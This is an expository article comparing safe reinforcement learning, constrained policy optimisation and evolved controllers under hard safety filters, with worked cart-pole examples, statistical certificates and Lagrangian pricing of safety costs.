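# Safe reinforcement learning and constrained policy search compared with evolved controllers under hard safety filters

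## Learned controllers, and what it means to call one safe

A controller, or policy, is a rule that turns what a system observes into its next action. Engineers can write the rule by hand, as they do for a thermostat, or let a computer find it by trial. The computer runs one version of the rule, often a neural network, scores the result and adjusts the rule. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to do this while keeping accidents rare or impossible. Evolutionary search produces the same kind of controller by generating many variants and keeping the better ones. Either method can be combined with a hard safety filter, which blocks unsafe actions or rejects unsafe controllers. Researchers in all these fields use the word "safe", but their claims differ greatly in strength, and some cover only the finished controller, not the trials used to find it.

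### A cart, a pole and a short track

A toy problem can introduce most of the vocabulary. A cart rolls along a short track with a pole hinged to its top, and a controller must push the cart left or right to keep the pole up and the cart away from the ends. In the version that Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documents, the state is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The action is a push of fixed force to the left or right. The controller earns a reward of +1 at every time step. The trial, or episode, ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from vertical, when the cart's centre passes 2.4 units from the middle of the track, or after 500 steps. The return is the sum of the rewards, so here it equals the number of steps the controller lasted.

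These parts make up a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the present state and action are enough to predict the next state. The cart's four numbers meet that condition, but position and angle alone would not, since a pole at 3 degrees may be swinging either way. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)].

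In plain balancing, dropping the pole also ends the reward, so pursuing reward also encourages safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) uses a version in which the two goals conflict, because the learned controller should drive the cart to the right as fast as possible without letting the pole fall. A designer can record the falls in a separate number, the cost c(s, a), and pose a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP): maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d, where J_c is the expected total cost and d is the cost budget.

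A low safety cost does not show that a controller does its task well. In the cart-pole experiment of *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017), a state counted as unsafe if the pole leaned more than 20 degrees while the cart was more than 0.3 units from the centre. The safest controller let the pole fall while the cart was near the centre, so it never broke the rule but had almost no performance.

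### How trial improves a controller

Gradient-based reinforcement learning uses feedback from individual steps. In *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations*, Anderson (1987) trained two small networks to balance a pole on a cart. The only training signal was −1 when the pole passed 12 degrees or the cart hit the end of the track at 2.4 metres, and 0 otherwise. One network chose the pushes, and the other learned v(s), a forecast of the discounted failure signals that would follow state s. After each push the program computed r̂ = r + γv(s′) − v(s), roughly the change in the forecast. A positive r̂ meant the system had moved to a state from which failure comes later or less often, so the program raised the probability of the push that led there. It lowered that probability when r̂ was negative. Random pushing kept the pole up for about 12 steps, while Anderson's networks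 averaged 120,000 steps per trial by the end of training.

Evolutionary search scores whole trials. An evolution strategy (ES), as Martínez, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining*, makes n copies of the controller's parameters θ and adds a different random perturbation σεᵢ to each. It runs each copy for a full episode, and copy i earns a total reward Fᵢ. The parameters then move towards the perturbations that scored well, by α · (1/nσ) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ, where α is a step size. A genetic algorithm (GA) breeds candidates instead of averaging them. Sazonov, Del Gobbo and colleagues, in *Failure-Free Genetic Algorithm Optimization of a System Controller*, encoded the 33 weights of a pole-balancing network as a string of 1,056 bits and kept a population of 100 strings. In each of 500 generations they ran every string as a controller, selected the fitter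 ones, recombined pairs of them and mutated some at random.

Reinforcement learning can pass credit back along an episode because the value of a state depends on the states that follow it. No equation ties a parent's fitness to its children's, so evolution assigns credit by survival. *AGAR* (2026), a paper on evolving programs with language models, argues that how often each method receives a reward does not explain the difference, since reinforcement learning often works with one reward at the very end of an episode. Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette (2011), in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same contrast as a search among value functions, such as Anderson's v, against a search among policies. Evolution has the advantage, as *EvoRL* (2025) points out, of needing neither the Markov assumption nor a discount factor. For safety, reinforcement learning can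 trace a cost to the push that caused it, which evolution cannot, but evolution can select on any verdict about a whole run, including a bare pass or fail.

### Where a safeguard can act

A designer can build safety into the training objective. The program then maximises r − λc, where r is the reward, c measures unsafe behaviour, and λ is a weight that Lagrangian methods adjust during training. Evolution can do the same through the fitness score. Sazonov and colleagues penalised any controller that reached a dangerous state, with a larger penalty the sooner it got there. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, classes safeguards in the objective as soft constraints. These safeguards need no explicit model of the machine, because the controller learns about danger from experience, but nothing stops it from trying unsafe actions while it learns.

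Another safeguard is a safety filter, which sits between the controller and the machine, checks each proposed action while the system runs, and replaces it if it is unsafe. In the fast-cart example from *Model Predictive Shielding*, a backup controller can balance the pole in place but cannot drive the cart to a destination. The filter switches between the learned controller and this backup so that the backup can always save the pole. Sazonov and colleagues used a cruder switch, which handed the cart to a conventional controller once it was more than 10 cm from its starting point or the rod was more than 5.7 degrees from vertical, with similar limits on both velocities. They set these limits inside the region from which the conventional controller could recover. *Model Predictive Shielding* uses "shielding" for any scheme that chooses between a learned controller and a backup. "Shield" can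 also mean, more narrowly, a filter that engineers compute in advance from a finite model and a formal safety rule.

The remaining place to check safety is between training and use, where a test passes or fails the controller as a whole. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) proposed "Seldonian" algorithms, which are built around such a test. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes how they usually work. The algorithm splits the data in two, chooses a candidate with one part, and tests it on the other. It returns "No Solution Found" if the evidence does not support a pass at the required confidence. In the 2017 paper's simulated insulin-dosing problem, the diabetologist's existing policy stayed in use when this happened. With about six months of data, the algorithm almost always returned a new policy.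 A standard algorithm returned one every time, whether or not the data could show it to be safe.

"Hard filter" can mean either of these last two devices, and confusing them causes problems. A filter on actions checks each push in the state where it would be applied, so it runs a thousand times in a thousand-step trial, and the controller underneath may be hopeless. A candidate test checks the controller only once, so nothing intervenes if the cart later enters a state that the test never covered. In the experiment by Sazonov and colleagues, the safety came from the switch, which kept the simulated pendulum from failing in 50 test runs. They stress that the genetic algorithm still produced faulty controllers in every generation and that the population did not become safer. Both devices are "hard" because they give a yes-or-no verdict with no trade against reward, but the evidence behind that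 verdict can be strong or weak.

### Three claims that go by the same name

The most common safety claim in reinforcement learning is that cost stays within budget on average, written E[C] ≤ d, where C is the total cost of one episode and d is the budget. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, place this claim at the lowest of their three levels of safety, where a system only encourages good behaviour. An average budget does not cap the cost of any single episode. Suppose each episode has 1,000 steps, each unsafe step costs 1, and the budget is 25. A controller that is unsafe at every step in 2.5% of episodes still meets the budget if its other episodes cost nothing, because 0.025 × 1,000 = 25. *SteinGate* (2026) warns of this pattern, in which many safe runs offset a rare catastrophe.

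Trained controllers do produce lopsided figures like these. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested trained controllers for 100 episodes each on a simulated navigation task with the same budget of 25. Controllers from constrained policy optimization (CPO), a standard CMDP method, had a mean cost of 19, within the budget, but their ten worst episodes averaged 139. They also performed poorly at the task, with a return of 2.9. Three rival methods earned returns of about 25, but their mean costs of 47 to 52 exceeded the budget.

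A limit on average cost does not bound the cost of any single run, even when the limit holds with high probability. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy its algorithm runs meets the expected-cost limit, and notes that a single trajectory may still exceed it. That probability refers to randomness in the learning process rather than to the chance of an accident during a run. In practice, experimenters must also estimate the average cost from a finite number of trials.

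A different claim bounds the chance of failure. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the system to stay within the permitted states for the entire run with probability at least 1 − δ. Small risks accumulate over a run. If each step carries an independent risk of 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Keeping the risk for the whole run to 1% would require a risk of about 0.001% per step. The risk per run can be much lower if failures cluster. If one run in 1,000 is unsafe at every step and the others are safe throughout, the average rate is still 0.1% per step, but the chance that a run fails is also only 0.1%.

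Published definitions of probabilistic safety cover different time spans. The probabilistic level in Brunke and colleagues' scheme sets a probability for each time step. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, describes a joint chance constraint that covers the whole episode. A controller called "99.9% safe" could therefore be very reliable, or it could fail in most of its runs if the figure applies to each step and the runs are long.

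Wachi and colleagues connect budgets to probabilities using the fact that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. A budget of 0.01 unsafe steps per episode therefore guarantees a failure probability of 1% or less, while a budget of 25 puts no useful limit on that probability, since no probability exceeds 1. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the most direct case, where the cost is 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost is essentially the failure probability. A CMDP can therefore express a serious limit on risk, but researchers often set budgets too loose to provide one.

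The strongest safety claim is that no trajectory fails, meaning that the cart stays on the track and the pole stays up at every step, whatever happens. Some limits require this guarantee, such as the limit on torque in a robot's joints, where Kushwaha and colleagues note that a single violation can cause irreversible damage. They observe that learning algorithms usually need an external mechanism, such as a safety filter, to respect such limits. A cumulative budget is not enough because, as *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a policy can satisfy the budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions.

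A claim that a controller is safe "whatever happens" always has limits, though. No number of successful trials can establish that failure is impossible, so the claim needs a proof, and the proof needs a model of the cart and bounds on friction, sensor noise and outside disturbance. Brunke and colleagues make the general point that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem's formulation. If the real track has more friction than the model allows, the guarantee no longer holds. A proof about a poor model may then be less useful than a modest failure rate measured on the actual machine.

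### Safe while learning, safe in service

Anderson's networks learned to balance the pole for very long stretches after dropping it or running out of track about 8,000 times. In a simulator these failures only use computing time, but with a real cart that many would be absurd. Safety during training is therefore separate from safety once the controller is in use, and any of the three claims can apply to either period.

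Wachi and colleagues list whether each of several dozen algorithms has a theoretical safety guarantee during training and after convergence. They list no guarantee in either period for CPO and the standard Lagrangian methods, and a guarantee only after convergence for several other expected-cost methods. Methods that correct individual actions, including a "safety layer" and one based on control barrier functions, are listed with guarantees in both periods, under the assumptions each method makes.

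The position of the safeguard explains much of this. A filter on actions protects the machine from the first random action for as long as it stays on, provided that its model or backup controller is sound. A test of candidate controllers protects only the period after the test, so candidates tested on the real machine can damage it before they pass or fail. For this reason, Sazonov and colleagues put a switch around their evolving controllers. They caution that the switch should remain in place unless its limits include every state the optimised controller will meet in service.

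*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends soft penalties during training and a hard filter at execution. That is sensible when training happens in simulation, but it assumes that the simulator resembles the world, and learned controllers often cope badly when it does not. *Neuroevolution of Behavior*, a book chapter on evolved neural networks, gives the example of a controller that kept a finless rocket stable by varying the thrust of its engines. It was precise under its training conditions but did not generalize well to changes in the rocket's parameters or the weather.

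## Evolving controllers and keeping those that pass a safety test

Evolutionary search can select controllers using any result from whole runs, including whether a controller avoided violations in every scenario. A scenario is one starting state together with one sequence of disturbances, for example a cart that starts 10 cm left of centre and meets a particular series of gusts. A program tests a controller by running it once in each scenario and fails it if there is a single violation. The search can use this result directly, without converting it into an average penalty that many safe runs can pull down. The program can also save any scenario in which a controller fails and test every later controller on it.

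The best argument for evolving a controller where safety matters is that the search and the safety test both work with complete runs. This argument holds even though evolution usually doesn't learn quickly. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, July 2026) develops it most fully, with an algorithm that evolves a neural network and returns it only with a statistical certificate of its failure rate.

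### How the search moves

A genetic algorithm starts with a population of random controllers, runs each one and gives it a score, called its fitness. It then picks parents, favouring those with high scores, for instance by drawing three controllers at random and taking the best. Crossover builds a child by copying some parameters from one parent and the rest from another. Mutation changes a few of the child's parameters at random. The children replace most or all of the old population, and the process repeats. Many versions also carry over the best few controllers unchanged so that they aren't lost by chance.

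This kind of breeding is crude. Sazonov and colleagues encoded each weight in their evolved pole-balancing networks with 32 bits, and flipping one bit could change a weight very slightly or enormously. Crossover can also work poorly on neural networks. Two good networks may do the same job with their internal units in a different order, and combining half of each can then produce a network worse than either.

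An evolution strategy avoids that problem by improving a single controller. The version in SMC-ES tests its random changes in opposite pairs. From the current parameters θ, the program draws a random direction ζ and runs two controllers, θ + ηζ and θ − ηζ, where η sets the size of the change. Call their scores h⁺ and h⁻. With t perturbed controllers, and so t/2 pairs, the search direction is

g = (1/t) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻) ζ,

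with the sum running over the pairs. If the two scores are 480 and 440, the parameters move towards ζ. If they are 455 and 457, the parameters move slightly away from it.

When η is small, h⁺ − h⁻ is close to 2η times the slope of the score along ζ, because the terms the two scores share cancel. Multiplying this difference by ζ and averaging over many random directions gives about 2η∇h, where ∇h points in the direction of steepest increase. Since g sums t/2 of these products and divides by t, it is half their average, or about η∇h. The program can therefore improve the score without computing derivatives, so the simulator can contain collisions, switches or any other code that has no derivative. SMC-ES also uses ranks instead of raw rewards, so that one extreme result cannot dominate a step.

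### Scoring a controller that breaks the rule

The simplest way to handle a candidate that violates the constraints is to discard it, which optimisation researchers call the death penalty. When lower scores are better, the program replaces the objective f(x) with a function that equals f(x) if candidate x meets the constraints and +∞ if it does not, so no reward can compensate for a violation. All violators therefore receive the same score. If every candidate in the first generation drops the pole, the search cannot favour those that came closest to holding it up.

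Diouane, Lucchi and Patil (2022), in *A Globally Convergent Evolutionary Strategy for Stochastic Constrained Optimization*, proved that an evolution strategy with a softened death penalty converges. Their algorithm starts from a candidate that meets or nearly meets the constraints. It samples a batch of candidates around the current one, ranks them, combines the best into a trial step of size σ, and accepts that step only if the score improves by at least a fixed multiple of σ². The step size grows after an accepted step and shrinks after a rejected one. Because simulation gives only noisy estimates of cost, the algorithm allows estimated violations of up to a constant times σ, and this limit approaches zero as the steps shrink.

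"Globally convergent" means that the search settles from any starting point, though not necessarily on the best controller overall. It reaches, roughly, a controller that no small permitted change would improve. The proof assumes a smooth objective and estimates that become more accurate as σ falls. For the reward, the number of trial runs that would guarantee this accuracy grows as 1/σ⁴, so halving σ requires sixteen times as many runs. The experiments also used the weakest kind of safety limit, a ceiling on expected cost. On all five constrained tasks, the method slightly exceeded the ceiling early in training but ended below it.

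Sazonov and colleagues used a fixed penalty, which subtracts points from controllers that violate the safety limits instead of discarding them. The size of the penalty is hard to choose. Suppose a reckless controller earns 500 points with 3 units of violation, and a careful one earns 420 with none. With a penalty of 10 points per unit, the reckless controller wins by 470 to 420, but at 100 points per unit it loses by 200 to 420. The break-even penalty is about 27 points per unit, but nobody can calculate that until the search has found both controllers. A very high penalty favors the careful controller here, but until the search finds safe candidates, it ranks controllers much as if violation were the only criterion.

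Another approach avoids the need for a penalty weight by ranking every candidate with no violations above every candidate with some. Between two safe candidates the higher reward wins, and between two unsafe ones the smaller violation wins. Selection can therefore improve a population in which every candidate is unsafe, which the death penalty cannot do. But it also discards an excellent controller with a tiny violation in favour of a mediocre safe one, even though the best safe controllers often lie close to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

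SMC-ES computes its search direction from an augmented Lagrangian score, in which the price changes during the search:

h = J − Σᵢ (λᵢC̃ᵢ + (μᵢ/2)C̃ᵢ²), where C̃ᵢ = max(Cᵢ, −λᵢ/μᵢ).

J is the total reward and Cᵢ the total violation of constraint i. The multiplier λᵢ sets the penalty per unit of violation, and μᵢ adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. With λ = 10 and μ = 4, the reckless controller above loses 30 + 18 = 48 points but still scores higher, 452 to 420. If λ rises to 30, it loses 108 points and scores lower, 392 to 420. The program adjusts both λ and μ after each batch, using the batch's average reward and violations. The maximum in the formula matters for constraints whose values can be negative, which means they are met with a margin, because it stops the score from rising indefinitely as the margin grows. In SMC-ES the total violation is never below zero,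 so the maximum has no effect as long as λᵢ is not negative.

A controller with a high augmented Lagrangian score can still be unsafe, since a large enough reward can outweigh a small violation. SMC-ES therefore uses the score only to guide the search. It separately records the best controller found so far, and a controller qualifies only if its violations on the current scenarios are exactly zero.

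### Letting confidence set the price

Some years before SMC-ES, *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) used a statistical test to balance reward and cost. In its algorithm, Safe Neural Evolutionary Strategies (SNES), the designer specifies the share of episodes that must be safe and the required confidence that the policy meets it. During training, SNES counts the safe episodes, s, and the unsafe ones, v. If all rates of safe episodes are assumed equally likely at the start, these counts give a Beta(s + 1, v + 1) distribution over the true rate. The current confidence is the share of that distribution above the required rate.

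While confidence is below the required level, SNES ignores reward and reduces cost. Above that level, it gives reward a weight of (c − c_req)/(1 − c_req), where c is the current confidence and c_req the required one, and cost the remaining weight. If the required confidence is 98% and the current confidence is 99%, reward and cost count equally.

One of their test tasks asked a simulated agent to follow a randomly moving particle closely without bumping into it more than a set number of times. The required success rate was 85%, at 98% confidence. Training brought the share of safe episodes to just above 85%, and the episodes that broke the rule earned more reward than those that kept it. This should be expected from a search that rewards performance, because using the 15% of failures the specification permits can raise the reward. A simpler version that used the observed success rate, without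 a confidence estimate, was safer than required and earned less.

The running count pools episodes from every controller the search has tried, so it can guide the search but cannot establish that the final controller is safe. Belzner and Wirsing therefore froze the current controller every 1,000 episodes and tested it separately. In these tests, confidence rose over training, though the search could still produce controllers that violated the specification. Their targets were also modest. By their formula, 24 safe episodes in a row are enough to establish an 85% success rate at 98% confidence.

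### SMC-ES step by step

SMC-ES requires zero violations, a much stricter standard, and uses the failures it finds to shape the next round of training. "SMC" stands for statistical model checking, testing a system by running many random simulations of it and counting the failures. The training loop comes from *Simulation-Based Design of Industry-Size Control Systems With Formal Quality Guarantees* (Esposito, Leva and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to an industrial model of 1,276 equations on an ordinary workstation. That method suited designs with few adjustable parameters, so Curcio, Mancini and Tronci replaced its optimiser with an evolution strategy that can handle the thousands of weights in a neural network.

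The ideal problem is to find the controller with the largest γ such that, in every possible scenario, its total reward is at least γ and its total violation is zero. No algorithm can solve this in general, because there are infinitely many scenarios and the dynamics can be arbitrarily complicated. SMC-ES begins with a finite set of scenarios, Σ, which it builds by sampling starting states and using clustering to keep the most representative ones.

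The program then optimises on Σ. At each iteration it runs the current controller in every scenario in Σ and records the lowest reward and the largest violation. Running every perturbed copy in every scenario would be too slow, so it selects the "Pareto-worst" scenarios. A scenario stays in this subset unless another is at least as bad on both reward and violation, and worse on one of them. The program runs the perturbed pairs only in this subset and uses the augmented Lagrangian to turn their results into a step. In the first round it averages each copy's results over the subset. In later rounds it uses each copy's worst result and takes smaller steps.

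Once optimisation stops, the program has a candidate with no violations on Σ and a minimum reward of γ. It then samples new scenarios and runs the candidate in each. A scenario counts against the candidate if any violation occurs or if the reward falls below γ(1 − τ), where τ is a small tolerance for lower reward.

If the test finds counterexamples, SMC-ES adds them to Σ and optimises again, starting from the current values of λ and μ. It stops as soon as the controller is good enough on the enlarged set, then tests it on new scenarios. If a test finds no counterexample, it returns the controller with its certificate. If the computing budget runs out first, it returns nothing, much as a Seldonian algorithm reports that it found no solution.

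A rare fault shows why the loop is useful. Suppose a controller fails in one scenario out of 200. A training set of 20 random scenarios has about a 90% chance of containing no such case, so the optimisation would probably never expose the fault. A test of 1,000 scenarios has a 99% chance of catching it. The failing case then stays in Σ permanently and, as one of the worst cases, is likely to help set the search direction until the controller can handle it.

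Curcio and colleagues also tried the method with random noise on the sensors and motors. The noise increased the number of search iterations but reduced the number of testing rounds, apparently because it exposed each controller to trouble that the test would otherwise have found later. On simulated walking and swimming robots, the certified controllers earned rewards competitive with those of reinforcement learning.

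Training requires a lot of computation. The simulated humanoid took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, or roughly 10,900 hours on one. Adding cores only partly solves this. On a lighter task, going from 128 cores to 1,024 cut the time from 4.05 hours to 1.02, a fourfold speedup with eight times as many cores, because the machines spent more of their time exchanging network weights. Curcio and colleagues regard this communication overhead as a fault of their implementation that a known technique could reduce.

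The safety test does not depend on evolution. It works on controllers from any source, and a reinforcement learner could train on the counterexamples too. Evolution's advantage is that it can directly score a controller by its worst reward over a set of runs or by whether any violation occurs. These quantities are awkward for a method that learns from individual steps.

### What an unbroken run of passes proves

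The certificate has two numbers, ε and δ. With confidence at least 1 − δ,

Pr(violation, or total reward below the promised minimum) ≤ ε,

where the probability is over scenarios drawn from the stated distribution. The two numbers describe different risks. ε limits how often the controller fails in use, counted per run. δ limits the chance that a worse controller got through the test by luck. Curcio and colleagues set both to 1%.

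The simplest test that can support such a certificate runs a fixed number of scenarios, n, and passes the controller only if none fails. Suppose the true failure rate p is greater than ε. Each scenario then passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. To keep the chance of being fooled at or below δ, it is enough that

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

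For ε = δ = 1%, this gives 4.605/0.01005 = 458.2, so the controller must pass 459 scenarios in a row. The Bayesian calculation in SNES requires only 458 because its prior acts as one extra success.

Requiring a lower failure rate adds far more test runs than requiring more confidence. Reducing δ to 0.1% raises the requirement from 459 passes to 688, while reducing ε to 0.1% raises it to 4,603. A failure rate of one in a million would take about 4.6 million passes. The test also rejects many good controllers. One that fails in 0.1% of scenarios, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has a 37% chance of failing at least once in 459 runs.

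The controllers in the SMC-ES paper had to pass "well over 1000" scenarios in a row, more than twice what the simple test needs, probably because the paper used a different statistical procedure. Jegourel, Sun and Dong (2017), in *Sequential Schemes for Frequentist Estimation of Properties in Statistical Model Checking*, distinguish testing whether a probability passes a threshold from estimating the probability itself. The simple test only checks whether the failure rate is above 1%. An estimate must come within one percentage point of the true rate, above or below, whatever that rate is, and this takes more evidence.

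A standard way to get such an estimate is to fix the sample size in advance, using a bound that holds for every possible failure rate. At ε = δ = 1%, this takes 26,492 runs. The sequential scheme in *On the Sequential Massart Algorithm for Statistical Model Checking* (Jegourel, Sun and Dong, 2018) avoids most of these runs by using results as they arrive. After each run, it computes a confidence interval for the failure rate, takes the least favourable value in that interval, and works out how many runs would be enough if that value were true. It stops once it has done that many runs. The permitted error δ has to cover both the risk that the interval misses the true rate and the risk that the final estimate is off; by default, δ is split equally between them.

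With no failures, this scheme stops after 1,064 runs at ε = δ = 1%. That fits the figure in the SMC-ES paper, and the follow-up paper from August 2026 cites the scheme for its own checking step. The additional runs provide an estimate that would remain valid if some scenarios had failed. A test that accepts only a perfect record does not need them for its certificate, and they make the test harder to pass. The controller with a 0.1% failure rate would now pass only about a third of the time.

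The calculation in each procedure assumes that the scenarios are independent and that the controller was fixed before the test began. Testing many candidates in turn weakens the claim, since each test gives an unsafe controller another chance to pass by luck. The certificate also applies only to the simulated distribution of scenarios and length of run, so it does not cover a gust stronger than any in the simulator or what happens after the run ends.

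### Growing the region that the certificate covers

A certificate that only covers a cart starting near the middle of its track is easy to obtain but of little use. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) presents Curr-ES, a method whose search enlarges the set of starting states. Curr-ES describes this set, the operating region, as an ellipsoid, which is a stretched ball with one axis for each dimension of the state. The state has four dimensions for the cart-pole and twelve for the simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors.

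Curr-ES takes its first ellipsoid from conventional control theory. Engineers write down an approximate linear model of the machine, then compute a linear controller for it and an ellipsoid that the model can never leave under that controller. For the cart-pole, the ellipsoid must also respect limits such as 0.35 m of travel to either side and a lean of 0.8 radians. The linear controller is used here to find a region where safe control is possible according to the model, so the neural network does not have to imitate it.

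1. Run the optimise-and-test loop on the first ellipsoid until a controller passes.
2. Lengthen one axis of the ellipsoid by a set fraction of the room that remains.
3. Starting from the current controller, run the loop again on the larger region.
4. If a controller passes, keep it and the larger region. If none does, go back to the last certified controller and region, and lock that axis.
5. Move to the next unlocked axis and repeat from step 2 until every axis is locked.

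Within each round, the program again uses the feasible-first ranking, this time to decide when to give up. It measures progress by the worst violation until it has a safe controller, and by the worst reward after that. The result is a controller, a region and a guaranteed minimum reward. The certificate applies only to the controller that passes the final test.

The search is greedy and never returns to an axis it has locked. A step that is too long can therefore rule out a direction in which a shorter step would have succeeded, but shorter steps require more rounds of training. The cart-pole took 2.5 hours and the quadrotor took 14.3 hours on up to 1,000 cores.

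Curcio and colleagues report that the final regions were 6.14 times as large as the first ones for the cart-pole and 224 times as large for the quadrotor. If these are ratios of volume, most of the difference comes from the number of dimensions, which is four for the cart-pole and twelve for the quadrotor. The average stretch along each axis is about 1.57 in both cases (the fourth root of 6.14 and the twelfth root of 224).

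The same geometry affects what the certificate means. The test draws starting states uniformly from the ellipsoid, and in twelve dimensions nearly all of the volume lies near the surface. The inner ellipsoid, with axes half as long, holds only 1/4,096 of the volume. A test of about 1,000 scenarios would probably include no starting state from it, although a drone in ordinary use may spend most of its time there. Runs that start near the surface and end at the target do cross the interior, which narrows the gap. Still, a 1% failure rate over the whole region does not imply the same rate over the part that matters most.

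### Running every candidate inside a filter

SMC-ES and Curr-ES let candidates fail in simulation and reject them afterwards. An evolutionary method can also apply a safety filter to every candidate during scoring. Sazonov and colleagues did this with their switch, and Robinette and colleagues likewise combined a genetic algorithm with safety mechanisms.

With a safety filter, the reward measures the candidate and the filter together. A candidate that would drop the pole after 12 steps and get almost no reward on its own instead runs to the end of the episode. This protects the machine and gives the search a full episode to evaluate. But two candidates that differ only in the unsafe actions they propose produce exactly the same run and get the same reward, so selection cannot favor the safer one. A candidate may even come to depend on the filter, pushing the cart towards the end of the track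 at full speed because the filter always stops it.

A penalty for each intervention separates such candidates. Suppose one earns 480 points and triggers the filter 60 times, while another earns 450 and triggers it twice. The second scores higher if the penalty is more than about 0.52 points per intervention. The designer can also make the penalty depend on the size of the correction, so that a slight adjustment loses fewer points than a complete reversal. Either version is as hard to set as any other fixed penalty, and if the filter intervenes when there is no danger, a high penalty favors candidates that are overcautious too.

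Counting interventions as violations in an augmented Lagrangian would let the search adjust the penalty on them automatically. The designer could then require zero interventions and check for that on fresh scenarios with a test like the one in SMC-ES. Passing would certify that the controller needs the filter in at most a fraction ε of runs. A certificate for the filtered system shows only that the controller and filter are safe together, so engineers who plan to remove the filter after training have to test the controller without it.

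## Putting the safety limit into the learning objective

Fixed penalties are as troublesome in reinforcement learning as in evolutionary search. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and assigned a cost to leaving a narrower safe zone. With a penalty of 1 point of reward per unit of cost, the robot ran its circle but built up enormous costs, while with a penalty of 5 points, it kept its costs low but never learned to earn any reward.

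*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) gives two reasons why a good penalty is hard to find. Tasks that offer more reward need a larger penalty. Reward also grows during training, so a large penalty can dominate at the start, when reward is low, and the controller may learn only to avoid cost and then get stuck. According to *CSPO* (2026), a smooth penalty, such as the square of the excess cost, usually becomes exactly equivalent to the constrained problem only as its weight goes to infinity, but large weights make learning noisier and the controller overcautious.

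Constrained policy search lets designers set a safety limit instead of choosing a penalty. They decide how much unsafe behavior to allow in an average episode, and the training program works out the penalty. People can discuss the limit in familiar units, such as collisions per run or seconds above a speed limit. If every reward becomes ten times larger, the right penalty does too, but the limit stays the same.

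Like other safeguards in the objective, a safety limit needs no model of the machine. That helps because designers cannot always write the limit as a rule about states or actions (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020, *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*). The robots in that paper's experiments sensed hazards only through a coarse imitation of LIDAR.

### The constrained problem written out

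A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) can have several cost functions cᵢ, each with its own budget dᵢ. The aim is then to

maximise the expected return J(π)

subject to Jᵢ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ dᵢ for every i.

The discount applies to costs too, so an unsafe step counts for less the later it comes. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of 1 per unsafe step, a controller that stays unsafe forever has a total discounted cost of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Experimenters often drop the discount and add up the costs over an episode of, say, 1,000 steps. A budget of 25 therefore sets a different limit in those experiments than in theorems that use discounted costs.

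The best policy under a safety limit may have to make some choices at random. Suppose a cart can use a fast controller, which earns a reward of 100 at a safety cost of 50, or a slow one, which earns 60 at no cost. If the average cost may not exceed 25, the fast controller breaks the limit and the slow one uses none of it. Choosing between them by coin toss at the start of each episode gives an average reward of 80 at an average cost of 25, the highest reward these two controllers can achieve within the limit. Half of the episodes still have a cost of 50, twice the limit. More generally, Kushwaha and colleagues state that a CMDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that stays the same over time but may have to choose some actions at random.

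When the model is known and the problem is small, a computer can find that policy exactly. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the standard method, which solves for x(s, a), the discounted share of time spent taking action a in state s. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares, so the problem becomes a linear programme. These shares can't be listed in a table for a robot with continuous joint angles and unknown dynamics, so its controller must learn by trial.

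### How the price finds its level

The Lagrangian method puts an adjustable price λ on cost. With a single budget d, it combines reward and cost in one expression,

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

For any fixed λ ≥ 0, the term λd is a constant, so the controller that maximizes L is the one with the highest total reward when the reward at each step is r − λc. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can search for it. Let g(λ) be the highest value of L for that λ. A controller within the safety limit has J_c(π) − d ≤ 0, so its L is at least as large as its total r. Therefore, no controller within the limit can have a total r above g(λ). The most useful λ is the one that makes this upper bound lowest.

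In the example of the two controllers, g(λ) = max(100 − 50λ, 60) + 25λ. This gives 100 at λ = 0, 85 at λ = 1 and a minimum of 80 at λ = 0.8, which equals the coin toss's reward. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, cite a proof that the minimum of g equals the best permitted reward in constrained reinforcement learning in general. The value λ = 0.8 also means that one more unit of budget would raise the best permitted reward by 0.8 units. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ "a learned price of constraint violation".

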